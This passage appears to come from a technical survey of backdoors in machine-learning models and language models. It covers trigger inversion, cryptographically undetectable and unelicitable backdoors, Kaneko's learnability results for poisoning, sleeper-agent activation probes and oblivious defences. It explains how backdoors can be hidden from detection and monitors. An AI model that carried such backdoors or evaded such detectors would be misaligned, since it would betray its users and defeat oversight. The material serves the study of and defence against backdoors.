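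A recovered phrase can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In the small Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In the Llama models, three or more of the trigger's five tokens often activated it, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. This tolerance makes detection easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reduce it with extra training, as SOS does in classifiers.

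Another detector based on memorisation looks for text whose second half is much more predictable given the first half than on its own. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in one TrojAI round that tested large language models.

### Long combinations and triggers with a meaning

Even fixed strings become hard to recover if the backdoor requires many of them at once. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is mainly about which triggers a defender can recover in theory, but it also tests PICCOLO on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each backdoor required between one and ten strings to appear together. Kaneko added likely strings suggested by PICCOLO to inputs, recorded which inputs activated the backdoor, and trained a second model on these examples to recognise triggers.

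With up to eight strings, the second model reached 95% accuracy using at most 10,000 examples, but with ten strings most runs failed. Kaneko gave PICCOLO the attacker's output, which a real defender often wouldn't have.

In images, searches succeed on fixed triggers and do worse on others, but this pattern holds only partly for text. In text classifiers, triggers based on sentence structure or word substitution were about as easy to detect as fixed phrases, because they left recurring words behind. There is less evidence for large generative models. The Microsoft scanner was tested only on fixed phrases, and Kaneko's defender learned sentence structures and writing styles from labelled examples instead of searching for them. None of these studies tested trigger inversion on a writing style.

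Inversion is weakest on triggers that depend on meaning. A backdoor might activate whenever the text implies that the year is 2028, whatever the wording, so there may be no phrase that recurs often enough to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* instead looks for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the backdoored behaviour, then compares that change with features that researchers can interpret. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

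The TrojAI report calls trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. But it still describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

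## What theory says can and cannot be recovered

When a trigger search fails, a better search might have succeeded, but whether one could always succeed depends on how the attacker gets the backdoor into the model. An attacker who controls the training or the weights can use cryptography to make triggers infeasible to find. This means that no efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, can find them, although a defender with unlimited time could try every input. An attacker who can only mislabel training data has no such protection against a defender who has examples of triggered inputs.

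### Triggers that only the attacker can make

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) build a backdoor from digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to a trained classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker's label replaces the classifier's own.

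In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The supplier can slightly alter an applicant's details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the application carries a valid signature and the model approves it. An honest application would almost never contain a valid signature by chance. Each signature is valid only for the message it signs, so a defender who has seen many triggered applications still can't produce a new one.

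A defender who can only query the backdoored model cannot distinguish it from the original. A defender who sees the weights may notice the checker, but no efficient procedure can find an input on which the two models differ. Such a defender could therefore detect the backdoor and still be unable to recover a trigger. GRASP makes a trigger hard for gradient descent to reach, whereas this construction prevents any efficient search from finding one.

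Retraining may not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network can be converted into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. Hardening relies on gradient descent, so it would have no effect on such a network even if it used the attacker's real triggers. However, a model that never changes during training would look suspicious.

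### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

A second construction in the same paper resists detection even by a defender who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and then left fixed. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure but draws those weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from the ordinary one would require solving lattice problems (problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding a secret vector to an input. The same vector works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the vector by subtraction and use the backdoor too.

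A search that reliably recovered this vector from backdoored models would also distinguish them from clean ones, which the theorem rules out. A search could still find other perturbations that work on both backdoored and clean models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the attacker can make with the key. An undetectable backdoor may therefore add little to the weaknesses a clean model already has.

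Bogdanov and colleagues extend the approach to deep networks whose fixed, random first layer compresses the input. The weights of clean and backdoored models have almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help tell them apart. This backdoor works in the opposite way from an ordinary trigger, because the secret vector changes the input substantially while the output stays almost the same. An attacker could use it to make a system treat two different inputs as equivalent. The proof requires the later layers to roughly preserve distances, which ordinary classifiers need not do.

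In both constructions the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the training data and the code would not reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client provide the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the model's supplier used them.

### Cryptography in a transformer's weights

Draguns and colleagues (2024) write a backdoor into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko describes their method as compiling cryptographic operations into the weights. They aim to make the backdoor "unelicitable", meaning that a defender with full access to the weights cannot make the model produce the hidden behaviour without the trigger. Similarly, password systems store a scrambled version of each password, which is enough to check a guess but not to work out the password.

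*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines two properties that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had achieved only separately. A defender can't detect the backdoor even with access to the weights, and can't use triggered inputs they have seen to make new ones. The construction requires honest developers to finish their training with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works without changing what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far too inefficient for practical use.

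### Backdoors that enter through labels

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker has less control. The attacker adds triggered examples with the wrong label, and the model learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Kaneko proves that this method cannot produce a cryptographic backdoor.

The proof concerns the trigger condition $V$, a rule that gives 1 for inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 for all others. The attacker labels a sample $S$ of inputs according to this rule and trains a model on it. $B$ is a test that gives 1 if the trained model produces the attacker's output for an input $x$. Together they define a function:

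$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

Lemma 1 states that this function is an efficient learner for the trigger condition. If the backdoor fails on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and activates on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of the others, then

$$\Pr[h_S(x)\ne V(x)]\le \varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$$

The proof shows that training and testing together form a learning algorithm. Both run in polynomial time and depend on the trigger condition only through the labelled sample, so they take labelled examples and return a function that predicts the label of new inputs. This function makes a mistake exactly when the backdoor does. For example, if half the inputs are triggered, and the backdoor fails on 6% of those and wrongly activates on 2% of the rest, the function's error is 4%.

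A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the condition equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn a condition, the attacker cannot install it through labels. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key that is part of the input, and a key in the weights got there only through the labels.

The result is of limited use to a defender, because rerunning the attacker's training only produces a second model with the same backdoor. A defender who recognises the attacker's output can already check whether an input activates the backdoor by running the suspect model on it. The lemma is mainly useful for ruling out a poisoning attack whose trigger condition the attacker's model can learn but a defender's model can't.

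### Experiments on language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the trigger conditions use lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy one, the backdoor activates if the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard one, it activates if the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

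The second condition is hard to learn because small changes to the input can switch the backdoor on or off with no visible pattern. Take a shorter list, (2, 10, 1), with weights of 300, 7 and 911. It gives 1,581, which leaves a remainder of 557 and activates the backdoor. Changing the last number from 1 to 2 gives 2,492, which leaves a remainder of 444 and doesn't activate it.

The table shows results with 10,000 triggered training examples. Accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggered and untriggered inputs, so guessing gives 50%. The first two rows give the range over the four models, and the other rows give the average. The last three conditions come from existing attacks.

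| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

In every case, the attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed. With the weighted sum, the attacker's models reached 82–87% accuracy on their own training examples, so they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. These results are evidence only about ordinary fine-tuning. With lists of 16 numbers, the problem is too small for its cryptographic hardness to matter, so Kaneko relies instead on the fact that such rules are known to be hard to learn with gradient-based training.

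### Where the labelled examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, but the purpose of trigger inversion is to find such inputs. Suppose the trigger is a random string of ten lower-case letters. A defender with a handful of triggered texts would see the shared string immediately, but one with none would have $26^{10}$ possible strings to search, about 141 trillion. A gradient search might do better if partial matches weakly activate the backdoor, but an attacker can train the model to ignore partial matches.

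Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself provide triggered examples, and suggests that defenders get them from deliberate testing or from analysing past attacks. Kaneko also tested backdoors that require several strings at once, using PICCOLO to suggest the likely strings, and measured how getting examples by inversion affected the number needed. Example counts rose in roughly threefold steps. With exact labels, the defender needed either the same number of examples as the attacker or one step more. With PICCOLO's examples, the defender needed no more than with exact labels for one or two strings, and about one step more for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko attributes the added difficulty to obtaining the examples, not to learning from them.

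The theorem is therefore most useful when inversion or another method already provides a starting point. Microsoft's scanner obtains triggers from leaked training data, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that recovers part of a trigger from the weights. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

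A defender who can only query the model may need many queries even with unlimited computing power. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) constructs two families of 48 possible backdoored classifiers, each with a different working trigger. The defender knows the whole family but not which member is the suspect. Every trigger has the same ASR in both families, and any given query returns each label for as many classifiers in one family as in the other. Yet five queries are always enough in the first family, and the second can require 15. Wrong labels can halve the remaining possibilities in the first family but may rule out only one at a time in the second. If the defender learns only whether the model returned the target label, both families can require 47 queries. Hwang and Seok confirmed these numbers with trained CIFAR-10 networks. The families are artificial, but they show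 that a defender can waste information by ignoring which wrong label the model returns.

### Federated attacks outside the theorem

Kaneko's lemma requires the poisoned inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs later used to test the backdoor. It also requires the trigger to influence training only through the labels of the poisoned inputs. A malicious client that pastes one fixed square on its images and relabels them meets both conditions.

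A3FL, DPOT, IBA and FTA generally do not. Their optimised triggers change during training, so the triggers on images from early rounds differ from the final one. Information about the trigger also reaches the model through the optimised inputs. The same applies to attacks that keep every label correct, such as Narcissus in centralised training.

The lemma does not cover a client that edits its weights by hand to encode a trigger. Model replacement, which scales up an update, is less clear. The scaling factor contains no information about the trigger, and Kaneko allows extra processing steps that depend on the trigger only through the labelled examples, so the lemma seems to cover scaled-up training on a fixed patch.

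An attack outside the lemma may still be feasible to reconstruct. Another of Kaneko's theorems covers any trigger condition that an efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples, however the attacker installed it. Kaneko also knows of no poisoning attack that uses optimised inputs to achieve cryptographic hardness. But even where the lemma applies, a federated defender would have trouble rerunning the attacker's training because the honest clients' data are private.

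### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to find a trigger in advance, since an attacker has to submit one to use the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
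3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original classifier with an ordinary input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and must say which.

One winning strategy is to label a random sample of inputs with the suspect classifier, train a new classifier on them, and compare the two classifiers' outputs on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the backdoor changes the output on one input in 100,000, a sample of 20,000 has only about an 18% chance of including an affected input, so most of the new classifiers learn the original behaviour.

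The sample must also be large enough to learn from. How large depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that with unlimited computation, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity proportional to $d\varepsilon$, up to constant factors. Reliable defence is therefore possible only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in $d$. For large neural networks, $d$ can be enormous, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

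Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits cannot be defended efficiently. An attacker could then hide the change so well that an efficient defender would do little better than guess, even with both the circuit and the trigger.

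Some defences are much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long series. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of uniformly random inputs go through 20 or more questions. The defender can flag any input that takes an unusually long path, without searching for a trigger. Similar checks are harder to design for other models. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula whose backdoor causes no unusual activity in any single part, so defences that look for rarely active neurons could miss some backdoors.

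*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes finding a trigger from detecting its effect. It cites simple classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, their area under the ROC curve exceeded 99%, and some worked without knowledge of the trigger. An attacker may be able to evade such a detector by training the backdoor against it.

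The trigger in the game is chosen at random, which limits how far the game applies to ordinary attacks. A BadNets attacker, for example, chooses the yellow square. If the attacker in the game could choose the trigger, the defender could not win reliably.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a defence that works without knowing the trigger or deciding whether the model has a backdoor. It averages the model's outputs over many noisy copies of the input, which works if the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

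Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, query the model at points that may be far from the suspicious input. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 10 but gives random wrong answers on some inputs. To add 3 and 4, the user picks a random number, such as 6, and asks the program for 3 + 6 and 4 − 6. It returns 9 and 8, which the user adds modulo 10 to get 7. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, so an error on "3 + 4" itself doesn't affect the answer.

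The same approach works for a model whose correct outputs lie close to a straight line. Suppose the correct output is $2x+1$, but a backdoor makes the model return 500 when $x$ is 10. The defender runs the model at 3 and 6, gets 7 and 13, and extends the line through those points to 10, which gives 21. Repeating this with other points and taking the median protects against a few corrupted answers. Small errors in the model grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, though a refined version of the method reduces this growth when the noise in the true labels is benign.

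Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. For that class, they can produce an entire clean model by using the suspect model only to find which components of the function matter, then estimating the size of each from clean data. The guarantees hold for any backdoor, including undetectable ones, as long as the suspect model is accurate on average and the true labels closely follow a function of the assumed kind.

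Defence may therefore be possible even where trigger inversion is not. FLIP's clients also harden a model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor, but they still need a search that finds effective triggers. The methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues rely instead on an assumption about the task. Their proofs do not cover image classification in general, because nobody has shown that the correct labels of photographs are such a simple function of the pixels.
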